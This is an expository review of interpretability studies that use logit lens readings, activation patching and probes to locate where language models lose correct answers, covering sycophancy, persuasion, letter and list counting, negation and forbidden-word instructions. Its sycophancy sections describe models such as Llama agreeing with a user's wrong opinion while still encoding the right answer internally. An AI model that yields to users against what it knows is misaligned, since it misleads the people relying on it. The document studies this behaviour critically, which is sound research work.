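Layer 32 is Llama's last, so a patch there only copies in the other run's finished answer. Inserting the plain run's state into the run with the opinion lowered agreement with the user's opinion by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement on plain questions to 47%.

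The patch should reproduce the plain run's answers exactly, and a 36% drop in agreement with the user may be that full effect if the figure means percentage points. Suppose Llama agrees with the user on 47% of questions when it reads the opinion, and gets a third of the questions wrong without it. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, a third of them will match the user's choice by chance, which is 11% of all questions. A complete swap would then lower agreement from 47% to 11%, or by 36 points, and the patch result would only repeat the difference between the two prompts' answers. If the 36% is instead a relative drop, agreement fell to about 30%, and the patch must have failed to reproduce some of the plain run's answers.

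Wang and colleagues don't say which token positions they patched. They took their lens readings at the answer position, so they probably patched there too.

A more informative experiment would patch every layer at both the opinion's tokens and the answer position. Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz (2025), in *How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?*, did this on a small scale with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Their prompts state that the capital of France is Paris and also that it is Berlin, then introduce the model's answer as either "the correct answer" or "the incorrect answer". They patched one attention or MLP output at a time. Recovery was strong at the word "correct" in layers 2 to 9, and at the final token from about layer 6 onwards. These ranges show roughly when the instruction passes from its own position to the answer position. However, the study covers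 only two facts, and the model isn't making an error when it gives the wrong answer, because the prompt asks for it.

### How a letter answer forms

The multiple-choice format also limits what the lens curves can show. They track letters, and a model could compute the answer, helium, before matching it to its letter, a step called symbol binding.

Wiegreffe and colleagues isolated this step with questions that contain their own answer. For example, they told a model that corn is yellow, asked it what colour corn is, and listed yellow among four options. All the models could name the colour when given no options, but some couldn't reliably pick the letter of the correct option.

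The researchers then patched the answer position between two versions of a question that list the correct option in different places. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching layer 24 changed the predicted letter, mainly through a single attention head. In the logit lens, that letter's largest gains came later, at layers 26 and 29. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, patching didn't decisively change the answer until layer 29. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the option's place in the list and layer 29 its label.

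Wang and colleagues' curves therefore show that the correct letter never takes the lead, but not whether the model had already selected the correct option. Llama might have selected helium by layer 15 and lost that selection before matching it to a letter. A probe trained to identify the correct option's text, whatever its letter, could test this.

### Where the opinion enters

Chen and colleagues patched the answer position at every layer. As a control, they also used a third version of the prompt that contains no opinion but swaps the letters of two options, so that helium is (B) instead of (D). Patching the plain run's state into this version has almost no effect before layer 17, so until then the state doesn't carry the letter (D) in a form that later layers use.

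Patching the same state into the prompt with the opinion starts to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. Between layers 12 and 16, the patch probably works by removing the opinion, since it can't be importing the letter. It could also be importing the choice of helium, which the control wouldn't reveal because helium is the correct text in all three prompts.

Removing a component, unlike patching it, cannot bring in the correct answer from another run. Chen and colleagues identified ten attention heads at or before layer 16 that had a large effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. On the selected questions, where Llama always followed the opinion, setting one of these heads to zero restored the correct answer in up to 44% of cases. It lowered accuracy on the plain questions by at most 6%. Patching the four strongest heads from the plain run reduced agreement with the opinion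 from 100% to 13.5%.

So Llama can often still answer correctly if the opinion doesn't reach the answer position. Because the heads act before any letter is readable, this is good evidence that the opinion prevents the correct letter from forming. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal is spread over more heads.

The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice, not the answer itself. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same whether the user named hydrogen or described it as "the lightest and most abundant element." The researchers then copied head outputs between unrelated trivia questions. The early heads' outputs raised the probability of the other question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as those of the later heads, which retrieve the answer.

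Instruction tuning appears to strengthen a mechanism that the base model already has. Seven of the ten strongest early heads in the instruction-tuned Llama were also among the ten strongest in the base version, but the tuned model's ten heads had less than half as much effect in the base version.

### Attention to the wrong option

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* that persuasive text can work in a similar way. They placed a passage arguing for a wrong answer before the options, then patched in activations of individual components from a run with a neutral sentence instead. In Llama 3, patching one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. That head copies whichever option it attends to, and the persuasive passage shifts its attention to the wrong one.

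To check this, they replaced only the head's attention weights and left the content at each position as it was in the persuaded run. The correct option's probability rose by 42.10 percentage points on average, compared with 47.28 when they replaced the head's whole output. The token for the correct option must therefore still contain most of the information the head uses to write the correct letter, but the model doesn't move that information to the answer position.

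Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to how such heads select tokens. On new questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points across four models and preserved at least 95% of the correct answers on neutral prompts. The correction may have learned to detect the option the passage promotes, so the gain doesn't prove that the heads can identify the true answer.

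### The case for erasure

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) argues that the model erases the correct answer. The researchers added a hint to medical exam questions, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". When the physician's hint was wrong, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 15%.

They place the erasure at the layer from which the hinted letter's probability in the lens stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. This is layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. But Chen and colleagues found that when the user gives no opinion, the correct letter first becomes readable at exactly these layers in the same two models. So the hinted letter apparently takes the lead as soon as any letter is readable in the lens, and the correct letter never visibly leads.

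Joswin and colleagues' main evidence comes from probes trained on runs without a hint. On questions where the hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. Because both linear and non-linear probes fail, the researchers infer that the correct answer is gone rather than stored in another form. But a probe trained only on runs without a hint may not detect a new form. To rule that out, they would need to train probes on the hinted runs as well.

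If the probes can identify the correct letter in hinted runs at layer 27 but not at layer 28, the model may have had the answer in a form the lens can't read. Chen and colleagues' control suggests that later layers don't use a letter encoded that early, since patching Gemma's state before layer 28 didn't transfer the letter.

The order of the prompt also limits what the hint could erase. The hint comes after the question and the options, so the states at their tokens are the same with or without it. In one of Joswin and colleagues' examples, Gemma's written reasoning gives the same correct laboratory values for a diabetic patient with or without the hint. With the hint, Gemma then picks the physician's option, which contradicts those values.

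They also tried to transfer the hint's effect by adding the difference between the hinted and plain states to the plain state, at the layer where the hinted letter takes over. This switched between 63% and 82% of answers to the hinted letter. The sum is just the hinted state, so the experiment is an ordinary whole-state patch. It shows that most of the hint's effect has reached the answer position by that layer.

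Adding the difference averaged over all questions changed at most 7% of answers. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the signal is specific to each question. But if the hints name different letters, averaging largely cancels the part of the signal that favours a particular letter. A separate average for each hinted letter would be a fairer test.

The two groups also disagree about expertise. Joswin and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the adviser became more senior, whereas Wang and colleagues report that claimed expertise changes agreement by at most 4.4%. One difference is that in Wang and colleagues' main test, users describe their own expertise. When Wang and colleagues instead described the adviser in the third person, Llama agreed with beginners on 23.9% of questions and with advanced experts on 35.3%. This supports Joswin and colleagues' suggestion that the wording matters.

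Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect the user's error even when they agree. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, whether the model judges the statement alone or under pressure from a user. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy, so the signal evidently helps the model resist. But most of the increase comes from cases where the model would otherwise have resisted, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the model gives in. A model can also detect that a statement is wrong without having the correct answer.

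### When the user only expresses doubt

An override is more plausible when the model has already given the correct answer and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Chen and colleagues' tests, this reply changed Llama's answer on 38.6% of questions. Only four of the ten most influential early attention heads were the same as when the user named a wrong option.

After the user's objection, probes found the correct answer in the output of several of the other heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the answer, but a probe can't show whether a head raises or lowers the answer's logit. Replacing a head's output with its output from before the objection helped restore the correct answer, but the earlier output could have supplied that answer itself, so setting the heads' outputs to zero would be a better test.

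Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of doubt with questions without answer options. They used probes to find directions associated with giving in, then shifted the outputs of selected middle-layer heads away from them. The share of correct answers the model abandoned fell from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B. Changing the MLPs or the residual stream worked less well, although a probe on Gemma's residual stream had reached 99.6% accuracy. The influential heads attended mostly to the user's expression of doubt, so they may transmit the objection without directly suppressing the correct answer.

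## Does a model that miscounts hold the right count inside?

Counting tasks are useful for finding where a model loses a correct answer, because the prompt contains everything the model needs and only one number is right. Three preprints from April and May 2026 report that linear probes can read the right count from models that answer wrongly, but the preprints disagree about what happens to that count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which studies letter counting, attributes the errors to late components that suppress the right count. Garcia asked models to count the items, such as cats, mentioned in a passage, and attributes the errors to a failure to read out the count. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave models lists such as "apple apple apple" and concludes that a late MLP overwrites the count with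 a fixed wrong number.

The models make different counting errors. On letter-counting prompts balanced between one, two and three occurrences, accuracy is near the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" almost every time, while Llama-3.2-3B spreads its answers nearly evenly. Shown ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14, while Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B correctly answer 10.

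In Garcia's main test, Qwen3-8B's top-ranked next token was not a number on any of the 600 prompts. In one version of the test, the model continued with text such as "Let's see, I need to count". Its score therefore comes from a forced choice among nine digits.

These models have at most 14 billion parameters. Screenshots in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) show that in November 2025, much larger chat models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but still gave wrong answers to altered versions of the question. Whether they make these errors for the same reasons as the smaller models is unknown.

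### What the probes read

For letter counting, the researchers trained a separate linear classifier for each letter and layer, and tested it on words it had not seen. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% at most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, it stayed below 80% at the answer position, so the model seems to lose some information about the count between the two positions. The count could also be stored in a different form at the answer position. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, low accuracy can mean that the information is absent or that the classifier is too simple to find it.

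The percentages are hard to judge without a baseline for each letter. The training set contains 1,000 words without the letter and 1,000 for each count that has enough words. If a letter rarely occurs twice in a word, the only classes may be zero and one, and guessing would score 50%. Words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe that detected only word length would beat chance. Testing on new words rules out memorised answers but not reliance on word length.

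Garcia and Venkatesh used regression probes, which predict the count as a number $\hat{n}$, and scored them by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (\hat{n} - n)^2}{\text{variance of } n}.$$

A probe can have a high $R^2$ and still give many wrong counts. If the counts 1 to 9 are equally common, their variance is 6.67, so an $R^2$ of 0.96 means a typical error of about 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the probe's output would give the wrong count about a third of the time. Garcia's results agree with this estimate. He used the probe's output to raise the logit of the matching digit. Accuracy was 65.6% with a probe at layer 0, where $R^2$ was 0.96, and 100% from layer 2 onwards, where $R^2$ was at least 0.994.

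The same calculation makes Venkatesh's probes look less exact. The lists had 3 to 15 items, which gives the counts a variance of 14. In Llama-3.2-1B, $R^2$ was 0.997 at the layer where the wrong answer took over, so rounding the probe's output should almost always give the right count. In Llama-3.2-3B, $R^2$ was 0.95 at the corresponding layer, so rounding would give the right count only about 45% of the time.

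Venkatesh's probes may also be measuring the length of the list rather than the number of apples. They were trained on 13 prompts that differed only in the number of apples. Each extra apple moves the answer position one token further on, so a probe could predict the count perfectly from that position alone. Garcia varied the length of the paragraph, the spacing of the animals and the number of distracting animals separately from the count, which makes this shortcut much less likely. A simple check would be to apply Venkatesh's probe to a list of nine apples and a banana. A reading of ten would mean that it measures the length of the list.

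None of this shows that the count is readable on the prompts a model gets wrong. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) checked those prompts separately in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They asked seven chat models of 14 to 72 billion parameters how many items a bracketed list contains. On the lists that a model miscounted, a probe at the answer position gave the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled counts.

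They also warn against simply counting the prompts on which the probe is right and the model wrong. In OLMo 2-32B, the probe was right on 96.2% of prompts and the model wrong on 69.8%. If these were independent, both would happen on about 67% of prompts, and the observed share was 66.5%.

### Does the right count ever take the lead?

Even if the right count can be read from inside the model, it isn't necessarily a provisional answer. To find out what happens to the count in letter counting, the researchers applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. They plotted the probability of the model's final answer minus the probability of the right count.

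The model's answer is the token with the highest final probability, so on a wrongly answered prompt the gap must be positive at the last layer. In the early layers both probabilities are usually close to zero, so the gap is too. Choosing wrongly answered prompts therefore guarantees that the curve rises somewhere, whatever the mechanism.

A model that guesses would show the same pattern. Suppose the counts 1, 2 and 3 each have a probability of one third before the last layer, which then raises one of them at random to 50% and lowers the other two to 25%. The model answers a third of the prompts correctly. On the rest, the wrong answer ends 25 points ahead of the right one, and the last layer accounts for the whole gap. But averaged over all prompts, the right count still has a probability of one third after the last layer, so the layer doesn't specifically suppress it.

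This matters most for Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers look nearly random. The researchers attribute about 7.5% suppression to its last MLP and 0.2% to the last layer's attention. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute 4% to the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9% to the last layer's attention and 8% to the last MLP. Since Qwen nearly always answers "1", these components may just promote "1". They would then appear to suppress the right answer when the count is 2 or 3 and to promote it when the count is 1. The same curves for correctly answered prompts would show whether this is the case.

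The researchers also state that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of its usual answer by about 30%. If all these figures are percentage points on the same prompts, and the 9% and 8% measure growth in the gap, then the gap grew by only 17 points. In that case, the right count's probability must also have risen, by about 13 points, in the layer that supposedly suppresses it. If the 9% and 8% measure something else, the figures can be reconciled in other ways.

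The researchers describe no middle layer at which the gap is negative, as a late override would require.

Garcia's lens readings are more direct evidence against a late override. Among the numbers 1 to 20, the lens at the answer position ranked the right count first on 41.6% of 500 prompts at layer 26, its best layer, and on 38.6% at the last layer. Chance could produce a net loss of three points with so few prompts. On prompts the model answered wrongly, the right count ranked first at an average of 2.4 of the 36 layers, compared with 1.8 for random picks among the 20 numbers. The lens was less accurate at the positions of the counted items, where it peaked at 23.4%, although a probe on the same averaged states reached an $R^2$ of 0.997.

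These scores understate what the lens could find because a sixth of the prompts have the answer 12, which Qwen3 writes as two tokens. The highest possible score is therefore about 83%, which is still far above 41.6%.

For the apple lists, Venkatesh recorded which number the lens ranked highest at each layer. With ten apples, the three models that fail settle on their wrong answers late, at layer 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, layer 26 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It is less clear what the wrong answers replaced.

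In Llama-3.2-1B, the lens's highest-ranked number just before layer 14 was 12. The right answer, 10, was among the top five tokens from that layer on but never first. The lens also gave 12 at that point for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so the 12 that the layer-14 MLP visibly overwrites has little to do with the number of apples. The states themselves do differ with the count, since it can be recovered from them almost perfectly with the probe. This contradicts Venkatesh's interpretation that the MLP receives the same input whatever the count.

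Llama-3.2-3B comes closer to a late override. For a list of ten apples, the lens showed 14 at layers 22 and 23, the correct 10 at layers 24 and 25, and 14 again from layer 26. But before layer 26 it also showed 10 for lists of 11 and 12 apples, 8 for a list of 9, and 6 for a list of 7. So the reading before layer 26 roughly follows the count but is often wrong, and it happens to be right for ten.

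This test doesn't work on Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the model writes 10 as "1" followed by "0". The lens ranked "1" first at one point before 8 replaced it, but that "1" could be the start of 10 or the number 1.

### Is the count out of the unembedding's reach?

Garcia explains the high probe score and poor lens reading by the angle between the probe's direction and the unembedding row of each number token. The cosine of this angle is the two vectors' dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Its absolute value averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 at any layer, compared with an average of about 0.012 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The cosine was 0.115 for a probe that predicts the token the model is about to write.

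The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. The direction that best predicts a count can differ from the direction in which the state moves as the count increases. When Garcia measured that movement as a difference between average states, the cosine was 0.038, about three times the value for random directions. A probe's geometry also doesn't show what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B into interpretable features. Removing the features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number of features that only the probe depended on flipped 6%.

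An average over digits also leaves out their order, which is what a readout needs. To turn a predicted count $\hat{n}$ into the nearest digit, the unembedding could give digit $k$ the logit

$$k\hat{n} - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{\hat{n}^2}{2} - \frac{(\hat{n}-k)^2}{2},$$

which is highest for the digit closest to $\hat{n}$. Each row's component along the count direction then has to grow with $k$. It could run from slightly negative for "1" to slightly positive for "9", and the average size of the cosine would not reveal the pattern. Garcia found something like this when the model had to name the largest number in a passage. The probe's average cosine with the digit rows was 0.019, no better than chance, but its cosine with the axis along which the rows are ordered was 0.088, well above chance. That second measure would be the better test for counting too.

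Garcia's best evidence for a readout failure comes from retraining only Qwen3-8B's nine unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 of its roughly 8 billion parameters. Accuracy in the forced choice rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. Garcia kept the rest of the model fixed, so the final states did not change. The information needed for these answers must already have been in those states, and the original rows did not convert it into the right digit.

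Reading the count with a probe and rounding it was 98.7% accurate. Garcia attributes the remaining gap to competition from about 150,000 other tokens, but the forced choice excludes those tokens. The gap is more likely due to this probe reading an early layer. At the last layer, $R^2$ was 0.974, which by the earlier calculation gives the right number a little over three quarters of the time. But a nine-way classifier on final states scored 100% in another test, so training the rows better might close the gap.

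In free generation, the retrained rows scored 0%. Garcia then left the unembedding alone and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a small correction to the attention weights that select tokens and determine what to copy from them. This version scored 83.1%. Garcia infers that the digit rows don't read the count, and that attention doesn't carry it to the end of the prompt in a form that lets the right digit outscore all other tokens. Retraining the rows fixes the choice among digits, while LoRA changes the state that the unembedding receives at every step.

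The 0% does not establish the second fault, though. In a separate run with a limit of eight tokens, the original model wrote a digit on 99.7% of prompts and the model with retrained rows never did, so the retraining seems to have made digits less likely. Garcia also trained a version of the rows to rank the right digit above every other token, and it did so on 60.3% of prompts. Free generation always wrote the highest-ranked token, so this version should score close to 60% on the same prompts. The 0% must come from different weights or prompts.

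LoRA's success is also not specific to attention. With one random seed, adapting the same attention weights gave 63.5%, while adapting only the MLPs gave 96%. Either correction may have taught the model a new way to count, or just to answer immediately with a digit.

Garcia also argues that adapting attention moved the right digit from a median rank of about 56,000 to first in a lens reading at layer 35. But in a separate analysis of the original model's output, the right digit ranked between 9th and 93rd. With the MLPs adapted, the model answered correctly 96% of the time, yet the right digit's lens rank was still 3,384. The lens reading evidently differs from what the unembedding receives.

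### Patching and removing the late components

In letter counting, the lens curves describe failures, but the researchers used activation patching only on pairs where the model favoured the right count on the clean prompt. That preference also had to be at least half a logit stronger than on the corrupted prompt. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers "1", so the clean prompts kept for it are probably mostly ones where the answer is 1. Patching can show how the letter and the word influence the preference for the right count, but it can't confirm what went wrong in the failures.

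The researchers found no attention head that clearly carries the count. They cite head 4 of layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B as evidence of suppression, because patching in its clean output lowered recovery by 10 to 15%. They place this head in the final layer, where the logit lens had shown suppression by attention. But the model has 36 layers, so at least three come after layer 32. A head can also have negative recovery when the model answers correctly, as the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small do.

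The researchers weighted each score by its own size when averaging, which could exaggerate the effect. If a head's recovery is +10% in nine cases and −60% in one, the ordinary mean is +3%, but the weighted mean is −18%. A few extreme cases could make a mildly helpful head look like a suppressor.

Venkatesh removed the suspected MLPs directly. The table shows the models' answers for lists of different lengths. For the last column, he replaced the MLP's output with its average over lists of different words.

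| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | Llama-3.2-1B, layer-14 MLP set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, layer-26 MLP set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, layer-26 MLP set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the MLP corrected none of the wrong answers and made the only right one wrong. Other components may also push the output towards 8, but nothing here suggests that the model held the right count internally.

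Llama-3.2-3B gives a better result than Venkatesh's summary suggests. Replacing the MLP's output with the average gives the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 apples and an answer off by one for 10, 12 and 15. It also moves the logit difference towards the right count at every length. Part of this may come from the average itself, because the model answers 11 when it counts a list of ten different words, and the average could carry over that answer. That would not explain the answers of 9 or 13. So this MLP probably pulls the model away from a roughly correct count, although the evidence is one prompt per length.

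Changing the separators adds some support. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the apples, Llama-3.2-3B answers 10, and the layer-26 MLP favours 10 over 14 instead of 14 over 10. But a layer that strengthens whichever answer is ahead would do the same. When Venkatesh reworded the question to begin "How many times", the MLP still favoured 14, but the model answered 10.

### Which account fits which model

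The letter-counting results are consistent with a count that is present at the word but only partly reaches the answer position, where the late layers then promote a default answer. They do not show the late layers overriding a correct answer. Garcia's results are the best evidence of readout failure, at least when Qwen3-8B has to choose a digit at a point where it would normally write something else. His evidence for a second fault in attention is much weaker.

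No single explanation fits the errors on the apple lists. Llama-3.2-3B shows signs of overwriting an approximate count in its late layers. In Llama-3.2-1B the right count is never the top prediction, so if the probe measures the count and not the position, a failure to read out the count is more likely. Qwen2.5-1.5B answers correctly when the lists use commas, so the spaces must cause its error, but they could either prevent the right count from forming or cause it to be overwritten late.

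Models that make the same mistake can also differ internally. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B both tend to replace odd list lengths with a nearby even number. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed the sign of a late MLP's output and halved its size. They chose the layer using some of the wrong answers and tested the change on others. It corrected about 20% of Qwen's errors but only 5.5% of Gemma's. Over the full range of lists, it corrected 84 of Qwen's wrong answers but made 182 of its correct answers wrong.

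In all these studies, the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the count the probe finds. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this in a 12-layer image model trained to count shapes. By the middle layers, a probe at the special position where such a model collects its answer predicted the count with over 90% accuracy. But replacing the state there with one from an image with a different count changed the answer only when the swap was made in the last layers. Middle-layer swaps at the positions of the shapes did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there.

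A probe can even miss information that the model certainly uses. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict the number each model wrote, using the state from which the model had just produced that number. On lists where the model answered wrongly, these probes were right only 40% to 76% of the time, well below the accuracy of the probes for the true count.

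## Would the answers improve if the late layers were skipped or altered?

Skipping the late layers would raise accuracy only if those layers spoil more correct answers than they fix. On ordinary text, the late layers change most predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) applied Mistral 7B's output head at block 27, with about 16% of the computation left, and found that the top-ranked token matched the model's final one only 33.7% of the time. Training a separate output head for that block raised agreement to 49.4%. Stopping early whenever an intermediate prediction had high confidence saved 6.4% to 26.9% of the computation, but the model predicted text significantly worse. According to *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026), intermediate predictions in most recent models approach the final one gradually and late, which limits early stopping.

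A choice between two given answers depends less on the last layers than the choice of one token from the whole vocabulary.

### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) looked for a wrong preference in the middle layers that later layers correct, the opposite of overwriting a correct answer. This single-author preprint covers 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

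The main test uses 278 pairs of contexts. The two contexts in a pair differ only in something like a negation, which reverses the right answer, and share the same two candidate answers. Deng reads the logit difference between the candidates at every layer with the logit lens, then subtracts one context's value from the other's:

$$D(l) = LD_a(l) - LD_b(l).$$

Any constant bias in the lens toward one candidate cancels out in $D$. Suppose "safe" is right in context $a$ and "dangerous" in context $b$, and at a middle layer "safe" leads by 1 in $a$ and by 3 in $b$. Then $D$ is 1 − 3 = −2, so the change of wording has shifted the lead toward the wrong answer. If $D$ is +4 at the final layer, later layers have corrected the error.

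Deng defines the wrong-dip as the largest excursion away from the final sign between 25% and 90% of the model's depth. Because this is a maximum over many layers, noise alone produces some dip. The final sign comes from the model's own output, so a right answer that late layers overturned would also count as a dip. But every model got at least 97% of the pairs right, so nearly all the dips are changes from a wrong answer to the right one, and there are hardly any failures in which to look for an override.

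Late rescue was most common in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, where Deng reports a "late-binding rate" of 13% to 19%, apparently the share of pairs whose answer settles only near the end.

To check the logit lens, Deng transplanted middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and measured which candidate they promoted. In Qwen2.5, these states did promote the wrong candidate. In Llama, the average dip was 0.72 with the lens but 0.023 with the transplants, so lens readings alone would greatly exaggerate how much Llama relies on its late layers to recover the correct answer.

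Deng then zeroed out everything that the last 15% of layers add. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 98% to 95%, a net loss of about eight pairs. Among the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11.0% of answers flipped, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On a separate set of questions about who did what to whom, the shares were 29.3% and 3.4%.

Deng considers this causal proof of late rescue, but part of the pattern follows from the method. Setting the last layers' contributions to zero makes the model's output identical to the logit lens reading at about 85% depth. If Deng also used the lens to measure the dips, any pair whose sign flips at that depth must have a dip, because 85% is within the range where Deng measures them.

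In a less circular experiment, Deng compressed the late MLPs by replacing their weight matrices with simpler approximations. Pairs with large dips were three to seven times as likely to flip as other pairs. Storing all the model's weights at lower precision also caused errors, but these were largely unrelated to the dips.

How much a model relies on late rescue also depends on its training. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in two ways, and both versions answered all the held-out questions correctly. Training on the answers alone raised the dip, measured by transplants, from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty when a wrong answer led in the middle layers lowered it to 0.043. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore respond very differently to losing their late layers.

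### Why failures alone are not enough

Suppose a researcher reads 1,000 answers at a middle layer and again at the end.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the middle layer | 550 | 50 |
| Wrong at the middle layer | 200 | 200 |

The correct answer leads at the middle layer in 50 of the 250 failures, or 20%. Skipping the late layers would recover those 50 answers but lose the 200 that the late layers corrected, so accuracy would fall from 75% to 60%. A researcher who examined only the failures would miss this loss, because the 200 corrected answers are all among the successes.

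The change in accuracy also doesn't show whether skipping the late layers selectively would help. On 1,000 questions, a loss of 15 points could come from 50 overrides and 200 rescues, or from no overrides and 150 rescues. A method that could recognise the 50 overrides and skip the late layers only for those questions would raise accuracy from 75% to 80%, but it would gain nothing if there were no overrides.

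### Forbidden words

In some tasks, the user wants a late override. *Semantic Gravity Wells* gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. The model avoided the word on 1,876 questions and gave it on 624. The table covers the 903 questions on which the expected word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction.

| At the last layer | Complied (465) | Failed (438) |
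|---|---|---|
| Word's probability without the instruction | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Word's probability with the instruction | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Last attention block's contribution to the word's logit | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Last MLP's contribution to the word's logit | +9.7 | +12.4 |

Some of the gap in probability is inevitable, because failures are defined as prompts on which the model produced the forbidden word. The lens curves for the two groups separate in the last six layers, 22 to 27. The word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model complies, but keeps rising when it fails. Reading the answer at the peak would therefore turn many successes into failures.

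Patching supports this location. In 125 successes spread over all levels of initial probability, the study replaced the state at the answer position with the one from the run without the instruction. Doing this after layer 27, the last layer, raised the word's probability by 0.38, but a last-layer patch always just reproduces the difference between the two runs. Doing it after layer 25 raised the probability by no more than 0.07, so the last two layers, which can still read the instruction at earlier positions, evidently do most of the suppressing. No single layer's attention output changed the probability by more than 0.10.

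In the same study, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. Looking only at failures could suggest that naming the word caused them by drawing attention to it, and the paper's first version did not make the comparison with successes. A better indicator is whether the instruction raised the word's probability, which happened in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes.

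### Negated sentences

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tried to repair errors on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They scored an answer as correct if a suitable word, such as "dog", had a higher logit than "frog", which would be right without the "not". Their 648 sentence pairs come from 162 questions, each worded four ways.

The researchers compared two ways to bypass late processing. One was to read the answer from an earlier layer with the logit lens. The other was to run every layer but, from some layer onwards, let the last token attend only to itself and the first token. Late attention then can't bring in anything from the rest of the sentence, but the MLPs work as usual. The table gives accuracy in percent for six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters.

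| Model | Ordinary sentences, full model | Negated, full model | Negated, lens at best layer | Negated, late attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 61.6 | 68.7 |

The researchers chose the best layer for each method on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which inflates the gains. With only 162 underlying questions, the lens's advantage of 2 or 3 points in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 could be due to this choice. Restricting attention gained 8 to 21 points, which is too large for this choice to easily explain.

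Restricting attention seems to reduce accuracy on ordinary sentences only slightly. Zhou and colleagues report that when they restricted it from the best layer onwards, accuracy on those sentences was already close to normal. Attention in the layers after that one helped only the ordinary sentences, so restricting it there still loses some accuracy. They tested only sentences of this one form, and the loss could be larger on other text.

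The repair can correct negated sentences and do little harm to ordinary ones without improving how the model handles negation. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 6 logits in the ordinary sentence and by 1 in the negated one. Lowering "frog" by 2 logits in both corrects the negated sentence and leaves the answer to the ordinary one unchanged. This kind of uniform correction would fit the researchers' explanation that late attention heads promote words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the sentence contains "not".

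The Llama result is hard to describe as a late override. The best restriction starts at layer 17, but at no layer did the lens show the correct word ahead on more than 53.6% of negated sentences. So for many of the answers that the restriction corrected, the lens showed no earlier lead for later layers to overturn. Attention around layer 14 brings information about the negated phrase to the last position, and MLPs at about layers 17 to 25 use it to promote suitable answers. Restricting attention leaves those MLPs in place, whereas reading the answer with the lens at layer 17 skips them. The late attention heads seem to strengthen the wrong answer while the right one is still forming.

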